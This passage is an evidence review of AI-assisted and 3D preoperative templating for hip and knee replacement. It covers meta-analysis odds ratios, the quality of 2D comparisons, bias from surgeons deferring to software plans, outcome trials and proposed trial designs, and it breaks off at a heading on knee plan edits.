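*Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*, by Taghavi and colleagues, is the largest summary of the evidence on hips and covers 32 studies published up to April 2025. It reports results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an exact match under two planning methods. The odds are the chance of getting an exact match divided by the chance of not getting one.

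| Exact match | Stem (95% interval) | Cup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted against 2D | 3.27 (2.52 to 4.24) | 3.96 (2.95 to 5.32) |
| 3D without AI against 2D | 2.00 (1.34 to 2.97) | 5.32 (1.89 to 14.94) |

The odds ratio of 3.96 applies to the odds of an exact cup match, not the match rate, so the gain from AI-assisted planning depends on how often 2D planning is right. If 2D planning gets 40% of cups exactly right, its odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3.96 gives odds of 2.64, or a match rate of about 73%. If 2D planning gets 70% right, the rate rises to about 90%. The odds ratio for the looser score, a stem within one size, is 4.52, but if 2D planning achieves that in 85% of hips, AI-assisted planning would achieve it in about 96%, a smaller gain.

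Taghavi and colleagues also report that AI greatly reduces "major" errors, which they define as discrepancies of more than two sizes. But the studies' counts of major errors include every plan that was not within one size. The odds ratio of 0.22 for major stem errors is therefore the reciprocal of the 4.52 and adds no new evidence.

The evidence on AI is also narrow. All 15 AI studies came from China, and 13 used the same program, AIHIP. Hip dysplasia is more common in Chinese adults than in American adults, and Asian thigh bones differ on average from those that many stems were designed to fit, so the program may do better or worse elsewhere. Most of the studies looked back at existing records. For major errors, the results showed a pattern that often arises when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

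The largest AI study with separate groups of patients, *Clinical application of artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional planning* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), compared 220 hips planned with AIHIP and 220 planned in 2D. The cup matched the plan exactly in 77% of the AIHIP hips and 40% of the 2D hips. These results are hard to judge because the researchers call their analysis retrospective but also say that they assigned participants at random, and at least one researcher worked for a Beijing company, Longwood Valley MedTech.

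Some table entries in the meta-analysis are wrong, so anyone quoting a single study from it should check the original paper. For a French study with 100 hips in each group, the table lists 88 exact stem matches for 3D planning and 69 for 2D planning, but the percentages beside these counts are reversed. The pooled odds ratio of 2.00 fits the counts. If the percentages were correct instead, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, and chance could explain the advantage of 3D planning for stems. Another entry lists 93 matches out of 99 hips for a group that had only 95. These errors do not undermine the main result for AI, which many studies support.

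A second meta-analysis, *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning* (Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues, 2026), found odds ratios of 3.85 for an exact cup match and 3.28 for the stem. These are almost the same as in the larger analysis because the two largely count the same patients. All eight studies in the second analysis are among the 32 in the larger one, and all eight are from China and on AIHIP.

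The same concentration appears in the wider field. Yapıcı identified 150 publications on joint replacement that tested an AI model or system in enough detail to judge whether it would work elsewhere. Only 27 tested a finished, unchanged model on outside data, and 12 of those were about a single commercial planning program.

### How good the 2D comparison was

The odds ratios depend as much on the accuracy of the 2D plans as on that of the AI-assisted plans. In the studies that Taghavi and colleagues pooled, AI-assisted plans matched the cup exactly in 54% to 91% of hips, while 2D plans did so in 15% to 72%. A program can therefore have a high odds ratio partly because the 2D plans in the same study were inaccurate.

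Surgeons elsewhere often do much better than that with ordinary X-rays. Dammerer, Keiler and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of digital templating of uncemented total hip arthroplasty*, reviewed 620 hips at an Austrian hospital and found exact matches for 51% of cups and 52% of stems, and matches within one size for 85% and 90%. *Overall Accuracy of Radiological Digital Planning for Total Hip Arthroplasty* covers 215 patients at a specialised orthopaedic hospital, where templating on the front view alone gave an exact match for 73% of cups and 78% of stems. Those rates are as good as many of the AI results.

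The implant affects measured accuracy. Most of the AI studies used the Pinnacle cup. In the Austrian hospital, 2D templating matched 63% of Pinnacle cups exactly but only 49% of Trident PSL cups, which are 1.8 mm wider than their stated size. The 63% figure comes from only 76 hips, and the patients differed from those in the Chinese studies. Even so, it suggests that a hospital with good X-rays and careful templating has less to gain from AI than the pooled odds ratio implies.

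The gain is probably largest in hips with unusual anatomy. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Application and evaluation of artificial intelligence 3D preoperative planning software*, planned 164 dysplastic hips with both AIHIP and 2D templates. The AI-assisted plans predicted the exact cup size in 84% of hips, compared with 64% for the templates. Almost all of the difference came from partly dislocated hips, the middle two of four grades, where about 91% of the AI-assisted plans and 68% of the templates were within one size. In the mildest and most severe grades, both methods were within one size in at least 98% of hips.

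Surgeons often place the cup higher than normal in partly dislocated hips, and need to know how much of it the remaining bone will cover. The software calculates that coverage in three dimensions, while a flat X-ray shows only its outline. Some of the software's advantage may also come from patient selection, since the researchers included only hips whose cups had ended up at good angles.

Experience matters little for 2D templating of ordinary joints. Dammerer and colleagues found no significant difference between certified hip specialists and other surgeons, and El Kayali and colleagues found none between junior residents, senior residents and fully qualified surgeons. But in the severely dysplastic hips that Danacı and colleagues studied, the resident matched 44% of cups exactly and the senior surgeon matched 74%. Software may help inexperienced planners most on such hips, but these are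 also the hips on which they are least able to recognise a bad plan.

### Knees leave less room for improvement

Two teams have reached opposite verdicts on similar results for knees. In the 424 knees studied by El Kayali and colleagues, 2D templates matched 52% of femoral components and 42% of tibial components exactly, and were within one size for 92% and 88%. They call this consistently high accuracy. Riechelmann, Lettner and colleagues (2023) had slightly better results but called the prediction imprecise in their title, *Imprecise prediction of implant sizes with preoperative 2D digital templating*. Park and colleagues give the results of that study as 55% and 53% matched exactly, and 97% and 94% within one size.

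Both verdicts are defensible because they concern different uses of a template. A hospital can use a template that is accurate to within one size to decide which few implants to have ready, but a surgeon can't reliably use it to choose among them, especially since a knee needs two main components. Both components were an exact match in only 25% of the knees in El Kayali's study.

Being within one size is also a low bar for knee software. Elsheikh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *3D imaging‐based AI models outperform demographic models and excel in tibial sizing*, reviewed 13 studies of AI that predicts knee implant sizes. Some of the models used no images at all, only facts such as height, weight, age and sex. They still came within one size for 92% of femoral components, about as often as El Kayali's surgeons did with X-rays. The difference shows in the exact matches:

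| What the model used | Femoral component, exact | Tibial component, exact | Femoral component, within one size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI | 80% | 84% | 98% |
| X-rays | 87% | 84% | 96% |
| Patient facts only | 46% | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy varies widely around these averages. The X-ray group includes the AI that Park and colleagues tested, which matched only 40% of femoral components exactly. In all but one of the 13 studies, researchers tested the models on patients from the same source as the training data. A surgeon at another hospital, using another implant, should therefore expect lower accuracy than the table shows.

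*Comparison of traditional template measurements and artificial intelligence preoperative planning* (Min, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small randomised comparison in knees. AI-assisted plans from CT matched the size of the femoral component exactly in 22 of 24 patients, compared with 16 of 24 for 2D templates. For the tibial component, the counts were 21 and 15. The surgeon knew the planned size before operating.

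### Separating CT, three dimensions and AI

An AI-assisted hip plan and a 2D template differ in the scan used, the number of dimensions and the planner, so comparing them cannot show how much the AI contributes.

CT by itself removes one common source of error, the magnification in X-rays. An X-ray enlarges the hip by an amount that depends on the hip's distance from the detector, and planners usually correct for this with a marker ball of known size. If the correction is 5% too small, a 52 mm socket measures almost 55 mm, more than one cup size too large. *Accuracy of AI-Assisted Methods in Preoperative Templating* also lists the patient's position as a source of error, since bending or rotating the hip changes the apparent offset of the thigh bone.

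A few studies vary fewer factors at once. The most useful is *Value of 3D preoperative planning for primary total hip arthroplasty*, by Huo and colleagues, who planned the same 59 hips with AIHIP, with manual 3D software and with 2D templates. It compared AI-assisted planning directly with conventional 3D planning, although Taghavi's team, who include it among their 32 studies, write that none of them did so. The table lists it with two others. In one of these, also among the 32, a team led by Brenneis built 3D plans from a pair of low-dose X-rays, without CT.

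| Comparison | What changes | Exact match: cup, or femoral component of the knee | Exact match: stem, or tibial component of the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues: manual 3D against 2D | CT and three dimensions | 71% against 41% | 76% against 49% |
| Huo and colleagues: AI against manual 3D | AI | 75% against 71% | 71% against 76% |
| Brenneis's team: 3D from X-rays against 2D | Three dimensions | 43% against 61% | 35% against 36% |
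| Park and colleagues: AI against a specialist, same X-rays | AI | 40% against 54% | 43% against 51% |

In Huo's study, manual 3D planning on CT had a match rate about 30 percentage points higher than planning on X-rays. There was no clear difference in accuracy between AI and manual planning on CT, with AI matching two more cups but three fewer stems. The study included only 59 hips, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in either direction. A plan took about 4 minutes with AI and 32 minutes by hand.

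The AI-assisted plans in that study also reflected human judgment. One researcher made every plan with all three methods the evening before surgery, and two experienced surgeons checked the plans and had them redone until everyone agreed. If the researcher saw the AI's cup size before planning by hand, they may have chosen a similar size, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

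In the pooled results for hips, AI-assisted planning has the higher odds ratio for stems and 3D planning without AI has the higher one for cups, but the intervals overlap in both cases. In knees, AI models using CT or MRI matched 80% of femoral and 84% of tibial components. Park and colleagues list a study of 239 knees in which people planning on CT matched 80% of femoral and 78% of tibial components.

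3D planning without CT brought no benefit in Brenneis's study, which had only 51 patients. Another small study in the pool, with 31 hips, found 11 exact stem matches with 3D plans from X-rays and 10 with 2D templates. The extra detail in a CT scan may therefore matter more than the 3D view. That could change as software gets better at building 3D bone models from X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Implant Positioning, Dislocation Risk Prediction, and Surgical Indications* describes a program that builds knee models from X-rays with an average error of 0.9 mm.

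Comparisons of people and AI working from the same X-rays have had mixed results. In Park's study, the specialist came within one size for all 81 tibial components. The AI did so for 89% of them, but took half as long. It sizes the bone from the front and from the side, then keeps the smaller answer so that the implant won't overhang the bone. As a result, it chooses implants that are too small more often than ones that are too large. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning* describes a more successful X-ray model, whose exact matches exceeded those of experienced surgeons by more than 22%, although the model and the surgeons were similarly accurate to within one size.

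There is good evidence that CT-based planning predicts hip implant sizes better than 2D templates, but only weak evidence that AI predicts them better than a person using the same scan. A surgeon who trusts an AI-assisted plan over a colleague's manual 3D plan because of its published accuracy is therefore crediting the AI with accuracy that comes mostly from the scan.

### How seeing the plan can raise its score

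These comparisons are also less reliable when they use the implanted size as the reference standard, because that size partly depends on the plan. If a surgeon defers to a wrong plan, the plan is counted as accurate.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Surgeons operate on 100 hips with an AI-assisted plan and 100 with a 2D template. In each group, the plan matches the cup size the surgeon would have chosen without it in 50 hips, so the two methods predict independent choices equally well. But the surgeons trust the AI more, so when they would have chosen a different size, they follow the AI plan half the time and the template one time in five. The implanted cup therefore matches the AI plan in 75 hips and the template in 60.

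| Invented example | AI-assisted plan | 2D template |
|---|---|---|
| Plan agrees with the surgeon's independent choice | 50 | 50 |
| Plan disagrees and the surgeon adopts it | 25 | 10 |
| Plan disagrees and the surgeon overrules it | 25 | 40 |
| Measured exact match | 75% | 60% |

The AI appears to be more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2, although the only difference is how readily the surgeons accepted it. The general rule is:

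Measured match = independent match + share of disagreements in which the surgeon gives way × (1 − independent match)

Suppose the AI plan and the 2D template would each match the surgeon's choice of cup in 40% of cases if neither influenced that choice. If surgeons never deferred to the template, they would need to defer to the AI in only 54% of the cases where they disagreed with it to produce the entire pooled odds ratio of 3.96. The bias also affects studies in which the surgeon operates from the AI-assisted plan and researchers draw the 2D template afterwards, because only the AI-assisted plan could have influenced the surgeon.

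A surgeon can usually feel that an implant is much too large, so deference to the software's plan probably matters most when two neighbouring sizes would both hold, which is common. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that the same knee can reasonably take more than one size, depending on where the surgeon positions the implant. Deference can therefore inflate the rate of exact matches between planned and implanted sizes more easily than the rate of matches within one size. The plan also affects which implants the staff have ready, and a surgeon may prefer a size already in the room to one that someone has to fetch.

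In *Accuracy and Reliability of Computerized Surgical Planning Software*, a study of shoulder replacement, one of the planners was also the operating surgeon. The researchers acknowledge that this surgeon may have stuck to the original plan despite what the operation revealed, so they had every case planned again at least six months later. The delay makes the earlier plan harder to remember, but it can't undo that plan's influence on which implant was used. A surgeon who plans the same way twice will still match that implant.

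A very high match rate can therefore be ambiguous. In one of the studies that Taghavi and colleagues pooled, 3D plans matched 289 of 290 cups exactly, while 2D plans matched 113. The 3D plans may have been very accurate, or the surgeons may have implanted whatever the plans specified.

### Studies in which the surgeon did not see the plan

Researchers can keep the planner from knowing which implant was used, so that the planner cannot adjust the plan to match it. To prevent the surgeon from deferring to the plan, they have to hide the plan from the surgeon. Xie and colleagues kept the planner from knowing the implant but do not report whether the surgeon had seen either plan. In Min's randomised comparison, the researchers who followed up the patients did not know which method had been used, but the surgeon did.

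Huo and colleagues hid all three plans from the surgeon, which makes their study the best available test of the objection about deference. The AI-assisted plans still matched 75% of cups, compared with 41% for the 2D templates. The odds ratio was about 4.3 for cups, slightly higher than the pooled figure, and about 2.6 for stems, slightly lower. Deference is therefore not needed to explain the advantage of AI-assisted planning over 2D templates. The study covered one surgeon and 59 hips, so deference may still have added to the match rates in other studies.

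Duchniewicz and colleagues studied knee replacements at their German hospital, where the software's plan routinely arrived after the date of the operation, so the surgeons could not have followed it. The plan still matched the implanted size exactly for 84% of femoral components and 71% of tibial ones, and was within one size for 98% and 93%. The software evidently predicts what experienced surgeons choose on their own. However, the study had no 2D plans for comparison, and the planned and implanted tibial sizes differed systematically (p = 0.003), although the study's abstract reports no significant difference.

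Even blinded results may not carry over to other hospitals. For the same family of knee robots, *Agreement and Systematic Differences Between Intraoperative ROSA Hip-Knee-Ankle Measurements* reports exact matches for only 42% of femoral components but 81% of tibial ones, the reverse of the German pattern. In 42% of those knees, the planned femoral component was larger than the one implanted. Those surgeons may prefer a smaller femoral component, in which case the planned size could differ from their choice and still suit the knee.

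### Standards that do not depend on the surgeon's choice

Plans can instead be scored against something other than the implant the surgeon used. Elsheikh and colleagues describe a study of an X-ray model in which researchers calculated the best-fitting implant from an MRI model of each patient's knee, so surgeons' decisions in theatre could not affect the answer. In another study, an engineer and a surgeon made a 3D plan together, and two other doctors who did not know the result checked it with ordinary templates.

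Elsheikh's team propose a common standard, roughly a size taken from validated 3D planning, with the alignment and position fixed in advance, and confirmed by a second experienced surgeon. This would prevent a planner from being marked wrong for choosing a different but equally sensible position. It would also favour 3D software, since a plan tends to agree with other plans made in the same way. The standard would have to be independent of the software under test, which rules out a shortcut taken by some developers of knee software, who trained and scored their models on default plans that surgeons had corrected. Any error the surgeons left in was therefore counted as a right answer.

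An independent standard also leaves out what the surgeon learns by feel in theatre, such as that the bone is soft and the cup must be larger to grip it, so neither kind of standard is enough alone.

A trial could measure the effect of deference directly. Researchers would have the software plan every operation but show the surgeon the plan in only half of them, chosen at random. Any difference in match rate between the halves would come from seeing the plan. If the true match rate were 60% when surgeons did not see the plan and 75% when they did, a trial with about 150 patients in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No published trial appears to have done this, although Huo's team have shown that surgeons will operate without seeing a plan that exists. To learn whether the surgeons who changed their minds were right, the researchers would also need a panel to judge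 each disputed size without knowing who had chosen it.

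## Trials that measured what happened to patients

A more accurate plan helps patients only if it improves the operation or the recovery. In hip replacement, studies have linked AI-assisted plans to shorter operations and more equal leg lengths, but patients' hips work about equally well afterwards with or without AI assistance. Longer trials of custom guides for knee replacement have had similar results. These studies involved real operations, so their findings apply directly to surgery, unlike most of the evidence on wrong advice.

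### Hip replacement

*Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis by Taghavi and colleagues, compared AI-assisted planning with 2D planning on patients' outcomes as well as implant sizes.

| Outcome | With AI-assisted planning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood loss | 36 mL less | 26 to 47 mL less |
| Operating time | 15.5 minutes shorter | 6.8 to 24.3 minutes shorter |
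| Difference in leg length | 1.6 mm smaller | 0.9 to 2.2 mm smaller |
| Harris Hip Score | 0.73 points higher | 0.03 to 1.43 points higher |

In most of the studies, patients with 2D plans lost an average of 200 to 400 mL of blood, so losing 36 mL less is unlikely to change whether someone needs a transfusion. A 1.6 mm change in leg length is also hard to notice, though it could still matter if it came from preventing a few large differences. An average can't show whether it did.

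The 15.5-minute average saving combines very different results. Of the ten studies with operating times, three found savings of 25 to 32 minutes and four found savings of about 5. In another, which used a robot along with the planning, operations took about 9 minutes longer. Taghavi and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who knows the right size needs fewer rounds of reaming and fewer trial implants. That could easily explain a saving of 5 minutes, but a saving of 30 is harder to explain this way.

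The Harris Hip Score rates pain and function on a scale up to 100. The gain of 0.73 points was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out any one of certain studies. They also compared the gain with the 15.9 to 18 points needed for an improvement that matters to patients. That comparison is too strict, because the threshold describes how much a patient improves after surgery, not the difference between two ways of planning it. In five of the seven studies with scores, patients with 2D plans already averaged more than 84, so a gain of 16 points would have taken the average above 100. The score may therefore miss modest benefits, but a gain of less than one point is negligible.

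Taghavi and colleagues also count a cup that is steeper by an average of 1.6 degrees among the more favourable outcomes of AI-assisted planning, but a steeper cup is not better in itself. The average angle moved closer to the common target of 40 degrees in two of the three studies that report it and further away in the third.

The largest AI study in the pool, with 440 patients, also had one of the biggest reductions in operating time. Yang and colleagues, who describe the study as both retrospective and randomised, report an average of 43 minutes with AI-assisted plans and 68 minutes with 2D templates. The AI group's Harris score was about 5 points higher three days after surgery, but the difference had disappeared by one month.

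It is unclear how the plans could have saved so much time. Yang and colleagues write that the plans did not influence the surgeons' choice of implant because the surgeons took no part in the planning. But in their account of the operation, the surgeon cut the femoral neck at the planned height and chose the cup partly from the plan. If the surgeons ignored the plans, something else must have shortened the operations. Following the plans could have saved time, but it could also have raised the rate of exact matches.

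### The randomised hip trials

Taghavi and colleagues class only two of the AI studies as randomised trials. In the smaller one, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 45 patients for 12 months, 19 with AI-assisted planning and 26 with 2D planning. Operations averaged 104 minutes in the AI group and 134 in the 2D group. Average blood loss was 53 mL lower with AI, but it varied so much between patients that chance could easily explain the difference. Surgeons always know which plan they are using, and one who expects the new method to be faster may work faster. Operating time is therefore weaker evidence than a measurement by someone who doesn't know the patient's group.

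In the other trial, *Is AI 3D-printed PSI an accurate option for patients with developmental dysplasia*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) planned all 60 dysplastic hips with AIHIP, the program used in most of the AI studies. Half of the patients then had surgery with 3D-printed guides made from the plan, and half had freehand surgery. The meta-analysis lists this trial as a comparison of AI-assisted and 2D planning, but the software recommended an implant and its position in both groups. The trial therefore tested only whether a guide helped surgeons carry out the plan.

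| Average result | With printed guides | Freehand |
|---|---|---|
| Error in cup inclination | 2.9° | 7.4° |
| Error in cup anteversion | 3.7° | 5.6° |
| Difference in leg length | 4.5 mm | 6.4 mm |
| Operating time | 80 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Blood loss | 406 mL | 397 mL |
| Harris Hip Score at 12 months | 95.5 | 96.0 |

The guides made the cup angles much more accurate, but the differences in operating time, blood loss and Harris score were small enough to be due to chance. Three patients in the freehand group and none in the guide group had legs that differed in length by more than 10 mm, which could also be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues assigned patients by bed number, a weak method because staff may be able to predict the group before a patient enrols. The nurses did not know which patients had been treated with a guide.

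Taghavi and colleagues repeated the analyses of operating time and leg length without each study in turn, including this trial, and both differences remained statistically significant. But most of the other studies used existing records, in which the patients who had a CT and an AI-assisted plan may have differed from those who did not.

Reviewers disagree about whether a third study, by Chen and colleagues, was randomised. *The role of artificial intelligence in preoperative planning for Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Khaje Mozafari, Moshtaghioon and colleagues, 2024) calls it a randomised trial, while Taghavi and colleagues call it a prospective cohort. The study covered 120 patients and found no significant difference in operating time, blood loss or leg length. Surgeons implanted more high-offset stems in the AI group, so the planning seems to have changed which stems they used without changing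 these results. Residents placed the implants on screen themselves, so the software mostly displayed the anatomy and the consequences of their choices.

The hip studies are also too short to show whether better planning prevents implants from loosening or wearing out. In the studies whose Harris scores Taghavi and colleagues pooled, the last check-up took place between one month and two years after surgery.

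### Junior and senior surgeons

AI-assisted planning might help inexperienced surgeons most, since they have more room to improve. The evidence for this is a single retrospective study by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), which compared junior and senior hip surgeons with and without AIHIP. Khaje Mozafari and colleagues report that the study included 120 patients.

Junior surgeons with the software had shorter operations and took fewer X-rays during surgery than those without it. Their patients' haemoglobin fell less, their patients' legs were closer in length, and the femoral offset and neck angle were closer to those of the other hip. Fewer of their patients had a loose implant or a fracture around it. For senior surgeons, results with and without the software did not differ significantly in leg length, offset, neck angle, operating time, haemoglobin or X-ray use.

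Seniors may still benefit from the software despite these results, because a difference can be significant in one small group and not in another even if the true benefit is the same in both. To show that juniors gain more, the researchers would have to test whether the software's effect differed between the groups, and the review mentions no such test. Senior surgeons also tend to operate on harder cases, which can hide a benefit, and hospitals may have introduced the software when juniors were improving anyway.

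A larger benefit for juniors is still plausible. With the software, plans predicted the implanted sizes about equally well for both groups, so the software may give junior surgeons a starting point that seniors can reach alone. Juniors may also follow plans more readily, since less experienced clinicians were often more easily swayed in the experiments on wrong advice. The surgeons who gain most from a sound plan could therefore also be the least likely to reject a faulty one. The study by Zhang, Li and colleagues can't show whether that happened, because it compared average results and did not identify faulty plans.

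### Knee replacement with custom guides

Knee surgeons have run longer and stricter trials, mostly of patient-specific instruments. With these instruments, the software or the manufacturer's engineer recommends the implant's position, and the cutting guide makes that position the easiest one to cut.

*Effect of patient-specific instruments compared with conventional instruments in total knee arthroplasty* (Hermodsson, Saari and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish trial that randomised 70 knees to custom guides planned from MRI or to standard instruments, and followed them for five years. The main outcome was the Oxford Knee Score, in which patients rate their pain and function out of 48. At two years, the guide group averaged 40.5 and the standard-instrument group 38.4. The 95% interval for this 2.1-point difference ran from 1.5 points worse with guides to 5.7 points better. Hermodsson and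 colleagues take 5 points as the smallest difference that matters, so the trial found no benefit but did not rule out one large enough to matter.

Operations took 104 minutes with the guides and 102 without, and blood loss was almost identical. The tibial component sat 1.4 degrees further towards bow-leggedness in the guide group. Surgeons had put tiny metal beads in the bone and the plastic insert, which let the researchers track the implant's movement to within a fraction of a millimetre. By five years, the tibial components in the guide group had tilted about 0.3 degrees further in the same direction. The researchers think this may mean a higher risk of loosening, but larger and longer studies would need to confirm it. Surgeons reoperated on two knees in the guide group and one in the other group, too few to compare.

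At one year, the guide group's score was 4.6 points higher, a statistically significant difference that had shrunk by the second year. Neither the patients nor the surgeons were blinded, and patients who knew they had received a custom-made guide may have rated their knees more generously at first. Many patients also scored close to the maximum, which limited the benefit the scale could detect.

The researchers also left out two knees that were assigned to guides but operated on without them. If surgeons abandoned those guides because they did not fit, the analysis omitted the cases most useful for studying faulty plans. Analysing every knee in its assigned group would have kept those two in the comparison, although an average over 32 knees would still show little about them.

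Other trials that Hermodsson and colleagues cite support the main result. A multicentre trial led by Theeuwen blinded both patients and assessors and followed its patients for ten years. A trial led by Rivrud followed its patients for five. Both found slight differences in implant position but no advantage in patients' own ratings of their knees or in complications.

Guides do seem to make alignment more consistent. *3D-Printed Patient-Specific Instrumentation Versus Conventional Techniques in Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Elsenosy, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 comparative studies of 2,704 knee replacements. The odds that a leg ended up outside the accepted range of alignment were 70% lower with printed guides. If a quarter of legs fall outside that range with standard instruments, about 9% would do so with guides. Blood loss was also lower with guides, unlike in the Swedish trial.

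*Efficiency assessment of intelligent patient-specific instrumentation in total knee arthroplasty* (Liao, Duoji and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from Guangzhou that tested the effect of a printed surgical guide separately from that of the plan. The researchers planned all 107 knees with the same AI program, then randomised patients to surgery with a printed guide or standard instruments. Neither the patients nor the assessors knew who was in which group. With guides, 11% of legs ended up more than 3 degrees from straight, compared with 26% without them. Operations took longer with guides, and the trial measured outcomes only in the period around surgery.

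Liao and colleagues also measured the thickness of the bone pieces the surgeon removed and compared it with the plan. At the end of the thigh bone, cuts made with the guide were closer to the planned depth by about a third of a millimetre, less than the thickness of the saw blade. The errors in the cuts did not correlate with the final alignment of the leg. The angle of the cut may explain more of the difference, because the surgeon set the standard instruments to 6 degrees for everyone instead of following each patient's plan. The team, like Zheng's, included employees of Longwood Valley, which makes the software.

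Better alignment may not help patients if they can tolerate errors of a few degrees. It may also fail to help when the target is wrong for the patient, because a guide reproduces a poor plan as accurately as a good one. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, freehand surgeons missed the planned cup inclination by an average of 7.4 degrees. Some misses of that kind will happen to correct a faulty plan, and a guide would prevent those as well as the harmful ones.

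### Models and overlays in other operations

In most trials in other fields, the software displayed the patient's anatomy and the surgeon made the plan. Khubzan and colleagues found 14 randomised trials of virtual, augmented and mixed reality. A team led by Shirk ran two of them, each with 92 patients, in which surgeons studied virtual models before using a robot to remove part of a kidney or the whole prostate. Another trial, with 50 participants, tested virtual models for repairing fractures near the jaw joint, and the models in all three trials did not recommend where to cut.

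Overlays used during an operation can also direct the surgeon's hand. The largest of the 14 trials, led by Ma in China, enrolled 150 patients and tested a headset that guided surgeons as they placed screws in the spine. Surgeons placed 98% of screws accurately with the headset and 91.7% without it, a difference of about six screws per 100. A misplaced screw can injure a nerve, but many cause no symptoms, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than this difference suggests. In a trial of 83 participants, clinicians placing an epidural in the upper back moved the needle 7.2 times with a mixed-reality headset and 14.4 times without it.

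These trials can show differences in accuracy or speed, but they are too small to show differences in complications. Half of them had 50 participants or fewer. A trial needs about 435 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the complication rate from 10% to 5%. The trials also measured such different outcomes that Khubzan and colleagues could not combine their results.

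The evidence on AI in surgery more generally has the same gap. Ahmed, Othman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, reviewed 21 studies and found that models often performed well in testing but seldom led to measurable gains in safety. The strongest result they describe comes from a randomised trial of 60 patients in which software warned the team before a patient's blood pressure fell too low. The depth and duration of low blood pressure fell to about a quarter of the comparison group's level. The users were managing anaesthesia, not planning an operation, and larger trials still need to test whether the warnings improve patients' outcomes.

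### Why an average can hide harm from faulty plans

Most of the hip studies compare one complete workflow with another, so a shorter operation could result from the CT scan, the 3D model, the software or the extra attention surgeons give to a new method. Only trials that hold the plan constant can show what one component adds. The trials by Zheng and Liao did this, but both tested the guide rather than the plan.

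The trials also rarely show whether surgeons followed the plan. Zheng and Liao measured how far the result was from the plan, but a cup 8 degrees off may be a slip or a deliberate correction. Lu and colleagues recorded on-screen changes to the plan, but all of their patients had AI-assisted plans, so there was no comparison group without the software.

A trial's average combines the benefit of sound plans with the harm of faulty ones. Suppose that 6% of patients have a complication when surgeons plan alone. The software's plan is sound in 95% of cases, and the complication rate in those cases falls to 5%. In the other 5%, the plan is faulty. Surgeons follow the faulty plan 60% of the time, and 20% of those patients have a complication. When surgeons reject it, the rate stays at 6%.

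| Invented example | Operations | Complication rate | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 9,500 | 5% | 475 |
| Faulty plan, followed | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Faulty plan, rejected | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| All operations with software | 10,000 | 5.5% | 547 |
| All operations without software | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |

A trial would show that the software prevents a net 53 complications per 10,000 operations, because sound plans prevent 95 and faulty ones cause 42. The benefit would almost double if surgeons rejected every faulty plan, but readers couldn't work this out from the net figure alone. A trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the net effect. If a small trial finds no difference, the software may do nothing, or it may help many patients and seriously harm a few.

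Recording which surgeons followed the plan would not be enough to separate the two effects. Surgeons are more likely to overrule a plan when the hip is deformed or the bone is poor, and those patients do worse whatever the surgeon decides. Comparing patients whose surgeons followed the plan with those whose surgeons overruled it would therefore make following the plan look safer than it is.

Hiding the software's plan from the surgeon in a random half of operations would measure deference, and it could also separate the benefit of seeing the plan from the harm. Every patient would have a CT scan, and surgeons who did not see the software's plan would make their own from the scan. An independent panel would then judge whether each software plan was sound or faulty, without knowing whether the surgeon had seen it or how the patient did. The difference in outcomes between the two halves would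 show the benefit of seeing the plan among patients whose software plans were sound, and the harm among those whose software plans were faulty.

The researchers would need to save several versions of each plan:

- the default plan, before anyone edits it
- the plan that the surgeon approves, with a reason for each change
- the size and position of the implant, measured on a CT scan after surgery
- any departure from the plan in theatre, and whether the surgeon intended it.

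For a random subset of patients, the surgeon should also record their own plan before seeing the software's, so that researchers can separate errors the software caused from errors the surgeon would have made anyway. Surgeons should do this for only some patients, because having already planned a case may make them defer to the software less than they normally would.

Such a trial could be a practical size if it measured implant position. With 1,000 patients and 5% of plans faulty, about 25 patients in each half would have a faulty plan. The trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the shift if each fault put the planned cup 10 degrees off, surgeons who saw the plan followed it 60% of the time, and cups otherwise varied about as much as the freehand ones in the trial by Zheng and colleagues. A trial of 1,000 patients would be more than twice the size of the largest AI hip study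 so far, but far smaller than a trial of complications would need to be. To study dislocation and revision, researchers would have to link the saved plans to a joint registry and follow patients for years. Registries would first have to start recording which planning software surgeons used.

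## How often surgeons change the software's plan, and how often it changes theirs

A few studies compare the software's default plan with the plan the surgeon approved, and their modification rates range from 0% to 91%. In others, researchers ask surgeons for a plan, show them a 3D model and ask again, to measure how much the model changes their plans. Nearly all the participants were surgeons planning operations, so the findings apply directly to surgical planning. Researchers have counted changes far more often than they have checked whether the changes were improvements.

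### Hip plans approved without an edit

The surgeon in the study by Lu and colleagues approved all 95 AI-generated hip plans unchanged, then implanted the planned cup size in only 62% of the operations. Most of the other cups were one size off. Fifteen cups and six stems differed from the plan by two sizes or more.

Someone who usually edited 5% of plans would have less than a 1% chance of leaving 95 in a row untouched, so this surgeon was either almost never dissatisfied with a plan on screen or saw little point in correcting it there. The second explanation is plausible for hips, because a wrong cup size in the plan matters little if the staff have a full range at hand and the surgeon will test the fit anyway. In that case, approval may have meant only that the plan was good enough to start from.

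These hips were also difficult to operate on because of dysplasia or an old infection, and scarring and lost bone can force changes that no one could have planned. The results were mostly good. The median difference in leg length was 1 mm, and no patient needed another operation within two years, although two had lasting nerve injuries. An experienced surgeon with standard instruments can evidently correct a plan successfully in theatre. This is a weaker safeguard against a wrong cup angle, because the surgeon cannot feel a wrong angle as easily as a wrong size.

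### Knee plans that surgeons edit constantly

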